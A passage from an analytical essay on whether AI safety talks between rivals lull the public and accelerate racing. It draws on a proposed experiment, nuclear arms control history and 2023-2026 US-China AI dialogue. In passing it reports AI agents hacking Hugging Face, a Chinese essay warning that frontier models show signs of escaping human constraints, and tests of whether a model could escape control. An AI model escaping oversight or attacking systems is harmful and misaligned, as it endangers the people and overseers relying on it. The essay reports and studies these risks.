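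- pairs that exchange statements about how seriously their companies take safety, which change nothing about the bag
- pairs that exchange the same statements while the researchers also remove some of the red balls and tell the players how many.

The unrelated chat controls for the possibility that any friendly contact might make people trust each other more. Comparing this chat with the empty statements would isolate the effect of talking about safety. The last group would show how players respond when at least part of their reassurance is warranted.

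Before and after the contact, each player would privately estimate the chance of disaster and the chance that the rival will choose Safe, and be paid for accuracy. If empty statements lowered the estimated chance of disaster and made Unsafe choices more common, that would be good evidence that false reassurance leads to racing. If they mainly raised trust and made Unsafe choices rarer, that would favour Sheehan's view that talks slow a race by making rivals look less reckless. If Unsafe choices became more common while the estimated chance of disaster stayed the same, some players may have used the statements to make a rival they meant to overtake less wary.

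A third participant could play a regulator who sees none of the balls and reads only that the two companies have held safety talks. The regulator could pay £1 to force both companies to choose Safe. If fewer regulators paid after reading about empty talks than after reading nothing, the talks would have crowded out regulation, as the voluntary programmes did in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues.

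Much of this would need only small changes to existing methods. Cherry and colleagues have already run a game in which groups faced a shared loss. They paid participants about $21 each for roughly an hour and found that nearly all of them understood the game. Players could not communicate, so the main addition would be a stage in which they talk to each other. Playing several rounds, as in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, would also show whether one reassured player can draw a more worried rival into racing.

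The experiment might need as many as 150 pairs in each group to detect a difference as big as the one between the 10 per cent group and the other two. Fernández Domingos and Han had between 49 and 70 pairs in each group.

Officials and company staff would make better participants than students, and the survey of public policy graduates suggests that researchers can recruit people with relevant experience. Even with them, the game would make compensation easier than in real life, because it would meet all four of Hedlund's conditions by design. If empty statements still did not lead to more Unsafe choices, that would be strong evidence against the third claim. If they did, researchers would still need to find out whether a cabinet or a company board makes the same mistake.

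## What nuclear arms agreements did to public fear and to weapons programmes

For much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated about the danger of nuclear war while building more nuclear weapons. Some people worried that agreements would give false comfort, but they disagreed about who would fall for it. Hawks feared that the American government would relax about the Soviet Union and neglect its forces. Opponents of the arms race feared that the public would relax about the weapons and stop pressing for limits. Both fears are forms of the lulling hypothesis, but they predict opposite effects on weapons building. The worry about AI dialogue is closer to the second fear, in which false comfort leads to more building.

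### The test ban of 1963

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). By 1959, radioactive fallout from the tests was turning up in American wheat and milk. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

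Campaigners wanted a ban on all tests, but the negotiators could not agree on inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so American officials wanted the right to visit suspicious sites. President Kennedy would have considered as few as five visits a year, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered only two or three. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left underground testing legal. France and China refused to sign, and together they carried out more than 70 atmospheric tests over the following years.

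The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed services, could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it in the Senate. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States needed an energetic programme of tests in every environment to stay ahead. They endorsed the treaty once the White House accepted their conditions, which became known as the safeguards: an active programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better means of detecting Soviet violations. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

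The American government does not seem to have felt that the treaty allowed it to relax. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) reports that the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that the treaty could increase American nuclear superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing. In private, he assured the West German chancellor that both countries should go on expanding their forces.

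Testing continued at a high rate after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, reports that the United States held more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. Scoville (1977) wrote that both superpowers tested at a higher rate than before the treaty, and called the treaty an environmental agreement rather than an arms control agreement. But the comparison depends heavily on the starting date. Neither superpower tested during a moratorium from late 1958 to September 1961, and they then tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. An average for the years before the treaty therefore combines almost three years of no tests with a period of about 100 a year. The treaty clearly moved testing underground, but the counts don't show that it made either country test more than it otherwise would have.

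### Did the treaty make people less afraid?

Two figures often appear as evidence that Americans stopped worrying. The Wisconsin Historical Society's *Living Under a Mushroom Cloud* reports 64 per cent in 1959 and 16 per cent in 1964, and credits Gallup but does not give the poll question. Boyer dates the lower figure to 1965 and says both are the share of Americans who listed war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem.

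The two figures probably come from different questions. Boyer's note cites both a collection of Gallup polls and *Hopes and Fears of the American People*, which drew on Gallup data, according to Time's *American Notes A Different Fourth*. The World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* describes an international survey from around 1960 that asked people an open question about their fears and worries for their country's future. The 64 per cent may come from a similar question. Someone who lists war among several fears for the future might still name unemployment as the most important problem today.

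Gallup's regular question about the most important problem also makes 64 per cent look too high. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) gives the results from 1960 onwards. In the summer and autumn of 1960, foreign affairs of all kinds made up between 46 and 60 per cent of answers. In November 1962, just after the missile crisis, about 24 per cent of answers named the threat of war and another 31 per cent named Cuba. If 16 per cent named war two or three years later, concern had fallen, but by much less than a drop from 64 to 16 per cent implies.

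A better measure is a question that Gallup asked repeatedly, in nearly the same words, about whether a world war was likely within five years:

| Date | Expected a world war within five years |
|---|---|
| August 1959 | 19% |
| September 1961 | 53% |
| April 1963 | 24% |
| June 1965 | 34% |

Most of the fall came before the treaty, and Smith attributes the low figure in April 1963 to the way the missile crisis ended. Two years later, after a major escalation of the war in Vietnam, more people expected a world war than before the treaty. Optimism did not rise around the signing either. The share who thought a peaceful settlement with the Soviet Union was possible was 48 per cent in June 1963 and 44 per cent in mid-August.

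Many people had barely noticed the test ban treaty. *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970) cites a survey in which 21.5 per cent of men and 47.3 per cent of women had no opinion on it or had not heard of it. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) reviewed more than 500 surveys and found that about twice as many people were aware of nuclear weapons as of arms control talks or agreements. Researchers could have tested whether the treaty reduced fear of war by comparing people who had heard of it with people who had not. If fear had fallen just as much among those who had not, the treaty was probably not the reason.

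Public attention fell much more clearly than public fear. In November 1962, 72 per cent of answers to the question about the most important problem named foreign affairs, compared with 20 per cent in June 1964. That year, as Congress passed a major civil rights law, Americans told Gallup that race was the most important problem. People can stop talking about a danger without deciding that it has become less likely, but either change may have much the same effect on a campaign that depends on volunteers and newspaper coverage.

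### Why the campaign against nuclear weapons faded

The campaign shrank quickly. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. Boyer calls this apathy, though in his later book *Fallout* (1998) he says more cautiously that public engagement diminished but by no means disappeared.

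*From Activism to Apathy* begins its explanation of public apathy with the perception that the risk had fallen. The treaties of the period gave the appearance of progress, and in 1974 a disillusioned former adviser to the American arms control agency dismissed them as "cosmetics". But Boyer accepts that the public was partly right, because relations between the superpowers improved after 1963 even as their arsenals grew. Cameron adds that the test ban was part of an unwritten understanding that West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone. The treaty may therefore have reduced the risk of war by more than its text suggests, and some of the reassurance was warranted even if few people knew why.

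The danger also became harder to see. Underground tests produced no mushroom clouds for television, and the government put less emphasis on civil defence. The treaty did contribute to the public's loss of interest in this way, by removing reminders of the danger rather than persuading people that it had passed.

Boyer's other explanations have little to do with the treaty:

- Nuclear power gave the atom a more cheerful image. By 1973, 37 nuclear power plants were in operation, and officials promised cheap electricity and medical wonders.
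- Nuclear strategy became a subject for specialists, and their theory of deterrence held that large arsenals would prevent a war.
- The Vietnam War took over the news and the peace movement. In a 1969 poll that asked for the two or three most important problems, 63 per cent named Vietnam and 2 per cent named the danger of nuclear war.

Vietnam cannot fully explain the decline of nuclear activism, because the Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the major escalation of February 1965. But some activists had turned to Vietnam even earlier. A student disarmament group at the University of Wisconsin dropped the nuclear issue in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam.

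The best evidence that people were sincerely reassured comes from Students for a Democratic Society, which became the main organisation of the student left. Soon after the test ban was announced, it published a manifesto that cited the agreement as a sign that the Kennedy administration wanted to prevent nuclear war and understood that this required deals with the Soviet Union. The group expected the government to manage the nuclear danger and turned its own attention to poverty and American intervention abroad. Its members were politically informed, and they gave the agreement as one reason for this shift. Another was their dislike of the cautious, top-down style of the older disarmament groups. When they went into poor neighbourhoods to organise, they found that residents cared more about rubbish collection than about the arms race.

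### Relief about one danger and neglect of another

The test ban largely solved the problem of fallout, which had brought many people into the campaign. Parents who had worried about radioactive milk had good reason to feel relieved when the superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere. But nuclear war was a separate danger, and the treaty did not remove a single weapon. If people thought of both dangers as "the Bomb", their relief about fallout could easily have turned into false reassurance about war.

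The same could happen with AI if a dialogue between companies led to safeguards that stopped chatbots from encouraging self-harm. If the parents relieved by this change had provided most of the support for stricter laws on advanced AI, those laws might fail even though the risk of losing control of a more capable system had not changed.

A fall in public pressure matters only if that pressure had been affecting policy. Graham concludes that it often had. Policies backed by 60 to 69 per cent of the public tended to prevail even against powerful interests within government, while public opinion rarely influenced decisions when support was below 50 per cent. In late 1959, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue the moratorium on testing, so a treaty of some kind had strong support. The same level of pressure after 1963 could plausibly have also produced a ban on underground tests, though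 the dispute over inspections would still have been an obstacle.

Graham also found that politicians usually mistake the opinions of a politically active group, less than a tenth of the population, for those of the public. This group's views change relatively quickly with media coverage and government policy. An agreement might therefore weaken the pressure that politicians feel even if most voters are as worried as before, and a national poll could miss this effect.

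### Did agreements lull governments?

The hawks' version of the lulling hypothesis is easier to test, because governments publish budgets. In *Superpower Arms Control*, Carnesale and Haass (1987) used historical cases to check common claims about arms control, including the claim that agreements lull the United States into spending less on defence. According to a review in *Foreign Affairs*, the book's evidence pointed to "quite the contrary".

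The American arms control agency commissioned the book and had an obvious interest in this answer. But David Trachtenberg, a prominent critic of arms control and former Pentagon official at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, agrees about the spending. In *Overselling and Underperforming*, Trachtenberg (2021) argues that governments have exaggerated the achievements of arms control. He says that the agreements did not reduce American military spending, and that administrations often promoted them to the Senate as requiring full funding for new nuclear weapons.

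This is strong evidence against the idea that agreements made the American government complacent about its forces, but it doesn't show that the arms race's opponents were right about the public. Military spending could have risen after an agreement because voters had stopped objecting, but also because hawks demanded something in return or because the Soviet Union was building more weapons. Looking at how the government defended particular programmes helps to tell these explanations apart.

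### SALT I and multiple warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in 1969 and led to the SALT I agreements of 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted each superpower to two missile defence sites. A separate five-year agreement limited each side to the missile launchers it already had or was building.

Neither agreement limited MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which allow one missile to send several warheads to different targets. A country with 1,000 single-warhead missiles could put three warheads on each and triple its total without building another launcher. A limit on launchers may even have made MIRVs more attractive, because they were one of the main ways left to expand an arsenal.

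The ABM Treaty should have reduced the need for extra warheads, since it left hardly any defences for them to overcome, but both sides kept adding them. Trachtenberg quotes a former Harvard professor's assessment that this became the main occupation of both countries' nuclear planners, and that the total was heading for more than ten times what they had once thought enough for deterrence.

American officials resisted limits on MIRVs because the United States was ahead in the technology, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*. They were trying to keep an advantage over an enemy they still feared, so false comfort is a poor explanation for their resistance. The advantage was temporary, and after 1972 the Soviet Union greatly increased the number of warheads on its land-based missiles and made them more accurate.

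The Nixon administration also told the Senate that SALT I would benefit American security only if major new weapons programmes went ahead. William Van Cleave, who had served on the American negotiating team, saw an "apparent inconsistency" in claiming that a treaty's success depended on building the weapons it didn't restrict. The argument made sense, however, as a concession to hawks. *The Purposes of Arms Control* finds that the administration's own aims for the ABM Treaty were also mixed.

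The talks also helped protect weapons from budget cuts. *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf, 2020) describes how Congress almost stopped Safeguard, an American missile defence system, in August 1969. The Senate split evenly, and the vice-president's vote saved it. When opponents tried again in 1970, the administration argued that it needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip in the negotiations, and the system survived. The United States then accepted tight limits on missile defence in the ABM Treaty, so in this case it did trade away much of what it had built.

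In 1983 a presidential commission recommended deploying the MX, a large missile that carried several warheads, partly as a bargaining chip to win cuts in the largest Soviet missiles. Woolf finds no evidence that the Reagan administration planned to give it up. The talks had helped justify the missile, but the START treaty of 1991 did not restrict it.

Woolf also doubts that building more weapons did much to produce agreements. American defence spending rose by 34 per cent between 1981 and 1986, but the START negotiations made no progress while it was rising, and the Soviet Union walked out in 1983. If Woolf is right, some of the weapons the government defended as bargaining chips achieved little or nothing in the negotiations.

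Cameron argues that new American weapons reassured allies who might otherwise have built their own. In the 1960s, McNamara thought that West Germany and as many as seven other countries could soon acquire nuclear weapons. If more advanced American forces helped to prevent that, they may have lowered the overall risk of nuclear war, even though they intensified competition with the Soviet Union.

### The opposing reading

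Trachtenberg agrees that administrations promised new weapons in return for treaties, but argues that the United States often failed to deliver them. It has cut its nuclear stockpile by more than 75 per cent since the end of the Cold War, and it delayed replacing its missiles, submarines and bombers until many were close to obsolete, while Russia kept modernising. Trachtenberg also warns that enthusiasm for further agreements may weaken support for replacing the old weapons, which is the original lulling hypothesis.

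The Soviet record is central to this case. Supporters of the ABM Treaty expected the Soviet Union to slow its missile programme once the United States gave up large-scale missile defence. Trachtenberg reports that Soviet strategic nuclear weapons instead grew from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. Seven years after the SALT I agreements, the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* described many of the arguments for them as little more than optimism. A broader historical study by the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) concludes that other countries have not generally copied American restraint. The institute's *Proceedings September 2025* (2025) is more pessimistic, and rates the chances of a useful agreement with Russia or China as "slim to nonexistent".

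These sources make a good case that some officials expected too much from arms control. But the Soviet build-up doesn't show that the agreements caused the American government to relax. In the same years, the United States was adding warheads and developing new missiles. The long delay in replacing American weapons came mostly after the Soviet Union collapsed, when any government would have felt safer with or without a treaty. Trachtenberg also mentions the perceived threat as a reason for the cuts.

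Even if this reading is right, it supports a different worry about AI, which is that talks might persuade the United States to slow down while China carries on.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Rivals can also make weapons safer without limiting them. A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where a rogue officer or an ally might otherwise have seized one. American officials described the idea in public, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar, because a Soviet weapon that was stolen or used without authorisation could have started a war that neither government wanted.

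The objection to sharing weapon locks is that safer weapons may be easier to deploy. A country that fears theft or an unauthorised launch might store its warheads well away from its missiles. With reliable locks, it might keep more of its weapons ready to fire.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 warheads and keeps 10 of them on missiles. Each of the 10 has a one in 10,000 chance per year of an unauthorised launch, so the total risk is about 0.1 per cent per year. Locks that cut the chance by 80 per cent would reduce the total to 0.02 per cent. If the country then put 40 warheads on missiles, the risk would rise to 0.08 per cent, offsetting 75 per cent of the reduction. With more than 50 on missiles, the risk would be higher than before the country had locks. If the locks didn't work but the government believed they did and put 40 warheads on missiles, the risk would be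 0.4 per cent.

Locks also do not prevent a launch that the government orders. A leader with missiles ready to fire may have only minutes to decide whether a warning of attack is real. More weapons on alert could therefore increase the danger of a mistaken war even if the risk of an unauthorised launch fell.

The American case is less worrying than this example. The United States had already placed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe before it fitted the locks, so fear of losing control of them had not been holding it back much. By the same reasoning, sharing a method for protecting an AI model from theft should be fairly safe if the recipient is going to build the model anyway, but it is riskier if fear of theft is the main reason the recipient has not built it.

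### How AI talks differ

A joint AI statement that sets no limits should need fewer concessions to hawks than a nuclear treaty did, so there is less reason to expect a build-up like the one that accompanied SALT I.

Public pressure also worked differently on nuclear weapons programmes. They depended on money from Congress, so opponents could try to stop one by voting against its funding, and they almost stopped Safeguard this way. AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers, so people who want to slow them down usually need a new law, and development continues if the public loses interest.

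More nuclear weapons didn't necessarily mean a greater risk of war. Believers in deterrence thought that a secure arsenal on each side made war less likely, and historians can't tell whether they were right by counting warheads. Much of the danger from AI comes from the capabilities of the systems themselves, so faster AI development is better evidence of rising risk than higher military spending was, unless safety research speeds up as well.

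Finally, nuclear weapons changed slowly enough to give the public a second chance to press for limits. Public concern faded after the test ban and stayed low until the late 1970s. In the early 1980s, a large movement began to demand a freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. AI developers release new models every few months, so even a two-year lull in public concern could span several generations of models.

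## Government talks on AI safety, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They accepted that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and agreed to study the dangers together and write national policies for them. But they set no limit on how fast anyone could build such models, and they recommended a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. The summit's separate statement on *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten technology companies as supporters, but does not list China.

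### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). The Chinese protested against American "restrictions and repression", according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). China-US Focus's *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that both governments were pleased to have talked, but made no decisions and issued no joint statement. MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade.

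Later that year, President Biden and President Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither made this depend on the other doing the same. Officials held no second round of AI talks for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

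Anthropic's Claude Mythos brought the two governments back to the subject. In April 2026, the company announced that the model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and gave access only to selected organisations, none of them Chinese. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first suspected hype, then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

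At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed this on 19 May but gave no terms (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers aircraft, beef and poultry but doesn't mention AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, spoke of a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists away from the most powerful models, but he didn't want to "stifle innovation" (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026).

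Shortly before the talks resumed, the United States and China signed a G20 text called the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. Bessent then discussed AI with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. After Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would count.

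The U.S. and Chinese governments used different names for the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and announced that China had agreed to the term. The Chinese text, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a regional summit in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". According to Bessent, they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained how that would work. China's official account of the meeting had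 one line on AI, which the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

No government accepted a limit on the speed of AI development at any of these meetings. The clearest commitments concern who makes military decisions, and a country can honour them while building more capable models as fast as it likes. Apart from the two-year halt, the record therefore fits the first claim of the four-step argument, which is that competitors hold safety talks but remain free to race.

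### Did leaders become less worried?

If the talks gave leaders false comfort, they should have sounded calmer afterwards. In the autumn of 2026 they mostly sounded more worried.

On 14 September, shortly before the dialogue resumed, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 24 September, the day of the Washington summit, he wrote of AI policy, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). By early November, he was saying he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

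The tone changed more than the policy did. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' headline was still *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A politician may also start talking about guardrails because voters are worried, without changing his own estimate of the danger.

Xi's public position hardly changed. In July he called for AI to stay "always under human control", and he repeated the phrase in Washington in September. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting included the same words.

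Other Chinese statements changed more. In mid-September, the Foreign Ministry responded to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown by criticising "fearmongering", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart.

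Two months later, on 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published a much more alarming essay. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing also warned that in an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress, AI might develop goals that people did not expect and could even threaten human survival.

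According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan calls the journal essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs adds that the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and that some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

In the essay, Qing Yuan acknowledges earlier statements by the G20, the BRICS countries and others, but complains that negotiations take years while the technology changes constantly, and that countries struggle to turn shared principles into compatible rules. Those statements had evidently not reassured Qing Yuan, and someone with these views is unlikely to assume that a joint statement provides protection.

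The talks may have had little to do with the *Qiushi* essay. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same dangers before the Washington summit. Thorbecke reports that a Chinese policy framework from September also added loss of control to its list of risks. *Qiushi* may therefore have published a concern that officials already held. If so, the Foreign Ministry was complaining about fearmongering while other officials planned for the danger, which is a good reason not to infer private estimates of the risk from public statements.

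### Did the public become less worried?

Americans were uneasy about AI after the September summit. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), a poll published twelve days after the two governments announced their dialogue, found that 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly.

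*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These polls measure concern at one point in time, so they can't show whether the talks lowered it. Concern might have been even higher without the talks.

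The polls suggest that public pressure for limits had not collapsed. In Graham's study of nuclear policy, majorities of this size tended to prevail. People who think AI is moving too fast may not support a particular law, but a legislator who wanted to act could expect public sympathy.

Americans also had other reasons to worry that autumn. In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that had 170 million views. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) describes other researchers echoing the warning. An announcement about an incident channel is unlikely to have reassured people enough to outweigh these events.

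### Did development speed up because of the talks?

The best public data on speed come from OpenAI, which released its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

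The acceleration began while official talks were halted, months before Trump and Xi agreed to resume them, so the 2026 dialogue cannot have started it. The earlier meetings are unlikely causes too. Trammell expects labs to respond to safety work after a delay, but the Geneva talks had ended more than a year and a half before the acceleration began and had given companies no reason to feel safer.

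Pretraining loss is only an indirect measure of racing. It can fall faster because researchers discover better methods, or because AI does more of the research, without anyone becoming more willing to take risks. The data also cover only one company, and they don't rule out that the 2026 talks later added slightly to an existing acceleration. A second increase in speed after May or September would be evidence that they did.

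The two governments also grew more competitive while there were no talks, and remained so as the dialogue approached. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its newest models, though it later lifted the order for one of them. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that the United States was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on foreign access to China's best systems.

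On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models (Lim and Kok 2026: *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Bessent met He Lifeng less than two weeks later.

Summits can also affect the pace of AI development for reasons unrelated to anyone's view of the danger. Around the time of the Beijing summit, the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip. Beijing held up the purchases because it didn't want Chinese companies to depend on American technology, according to DigiChina. If the chips do arrive and Chinese AI speeds up, observers could easily mistake the effect of a trade decision for an effect of the safety talks.

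The third claim also covers people who resist limits they would otherwise have accepted. The most suggestive evidence is Trump's post on the day of the Washington summit, which described leaving AI policy alone as "China's position also". Trump was already opposing regulation on the grounds that it would help China, so at most the talks let him claim that China agreed, as a further argument against new rules.

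In the weeks after the summit, Chinese officials announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, which suggests the government had not decided it could relax about AI safety.

### No autumn without talks to compare with

Rising alarm could hide a calming effect of the talks. Suppose, hypothetically, that a leader put the chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent in March. Without the talks, Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and the researchers' warnings would have raised that estimate to 8 per cent by November, but friendly summits kept it to 6 per cent. The leader would sound twice as worried as in March, even though the talks had lowered the estimate by two percentage points. If nothing about the technology or its safeguards had improved, all of that reduction would be false reassurance.

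The timing of the talks makes their effects harder to judge. Governments tend to start talking after a scare, as they did after Mythos, so talks will often coincide with rising fear and rapid progress even if they cause neither. Fear may also fade within a few months whether or not anyone meets, which would make the talks look as if they had reduced it.

The two-year halt isn't a clean comparison either. Only the official talks stopped, and according to Thorbecke, Chinese and Western groups have held a dozen less formal discussions since 2023, some with officials attending in a private capacity. The halt also spanned a change of American president and a trade war. American companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, the same month official talks resumed.

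The record from 2023 to 2026 is too short to show whether dialogue raises or lowers perceived risk, or whether it speeds up or slows down development. Only a very large effect would be visible, such as a leader citing the talks as proof that the danger had passed, and no such statement stands out.

### Comfort, cover, weakness or alarm

Close observers interpret the talks very differently, and some suspect that the talks hide the competition. After the Beijing summit, Liu wrote in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* that other countries had reason to worry about whether the new "strategic stability" would restrain the rivalry or conceal it. Roytburg observes that Xi's language about human control let Beijing present itself as the responsible party in a week when one of Xi's main requests was looser American chip controls.

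Some American supporters of dialogue have competitive reasons for it. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat in China, values the talks as a way to see where Chinese AI is going and to understand weaknesses that the United States might exploit. The talks needn't be a cover for these aims, since Chu stated them publicly, but her reasons hardly suggest that the talks have made her less wary.

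It is harder to find officials whom the talks have sincerely reassured. In May, Bessent said he was confident of a "smooth transition" to AI's new capabilities while describing how the Treasury was helping American banks fix their software. His confidence therefore seems more likely to have come from that domestic work than from the discussions with China.

Another common view is that the talks are too weak to reassure anyone. The September summit produced "no major breakthroughs", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks the proposed alert system would be easy to set up but that "little will change" in the competition, partly because companies will keep seeking an advantage. Earlier direct lines between the two governments have not always worked. In 1999, American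 officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

Thorbecke calls the Shenzhen agreement on military AI "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation, and responds to Trump's unexplained guardrails with "I guess we can relax then." If most people reacted this way, the second claim of the four-step argument would fail. But Thorbecke writes about Asian technology for a living, and a busy legislator who sees only a headline about a new safety channel may be easier to impress.

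The most hopeful view is that talks spread concern about AI while limiting the worst-case assumptions about the rival that worry Sheehan. Scott Singer, who has also written for Carnegie, and Christina Knight want the two governments to build a shared understanding of the risks and exchange ways of reducing them. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University would settle for less, and argued in an Associated Press interview that Trump and Xi only needed to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, because this would give others the political space to act.

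Thorbecke wrote before the Washington summit that each side should see enough of the other's fears and safeguards to "keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration". American officials can now see more of China's safety work. In one analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, only 3.6 per cent came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published outside evaluations of severe risks from its latest model, and DeepSeek has commissioned a test of whether one of its systems could escape human control. American officials who know this will find it harder to argue that China ignores safety.

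But the official talks can't explain China's growing interest in safety, for the same reason that they can't explain OpenAI's acceleration. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, while the talks were halted. Visibility also has a risk, because Emery-Xu and colleagues found that learning that a race is close can intensify it.

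For now, the evidence best supports the claim that the talks are too weak to matter. Their texts offer little reassurance, and both sides have many other reasons for alarm. This could change if the talks began to produce results that looked more substantial than they were.

### Beijing's fear of containment

Chinese officials have another reason not to be reassured by safety talks, because they suspect the talks are a trap. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned before the dialogue resumed that it could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July, Xi called for human control of AI while objecting to "overstretching the national security concept". The state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

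The *Qiushi* essay makes the same complaint a few paragraphs after its warning about human survival. Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries for turning AI into a security issue and repeatedly imposing export controls, and argues that the resulting distrust has held back cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment.

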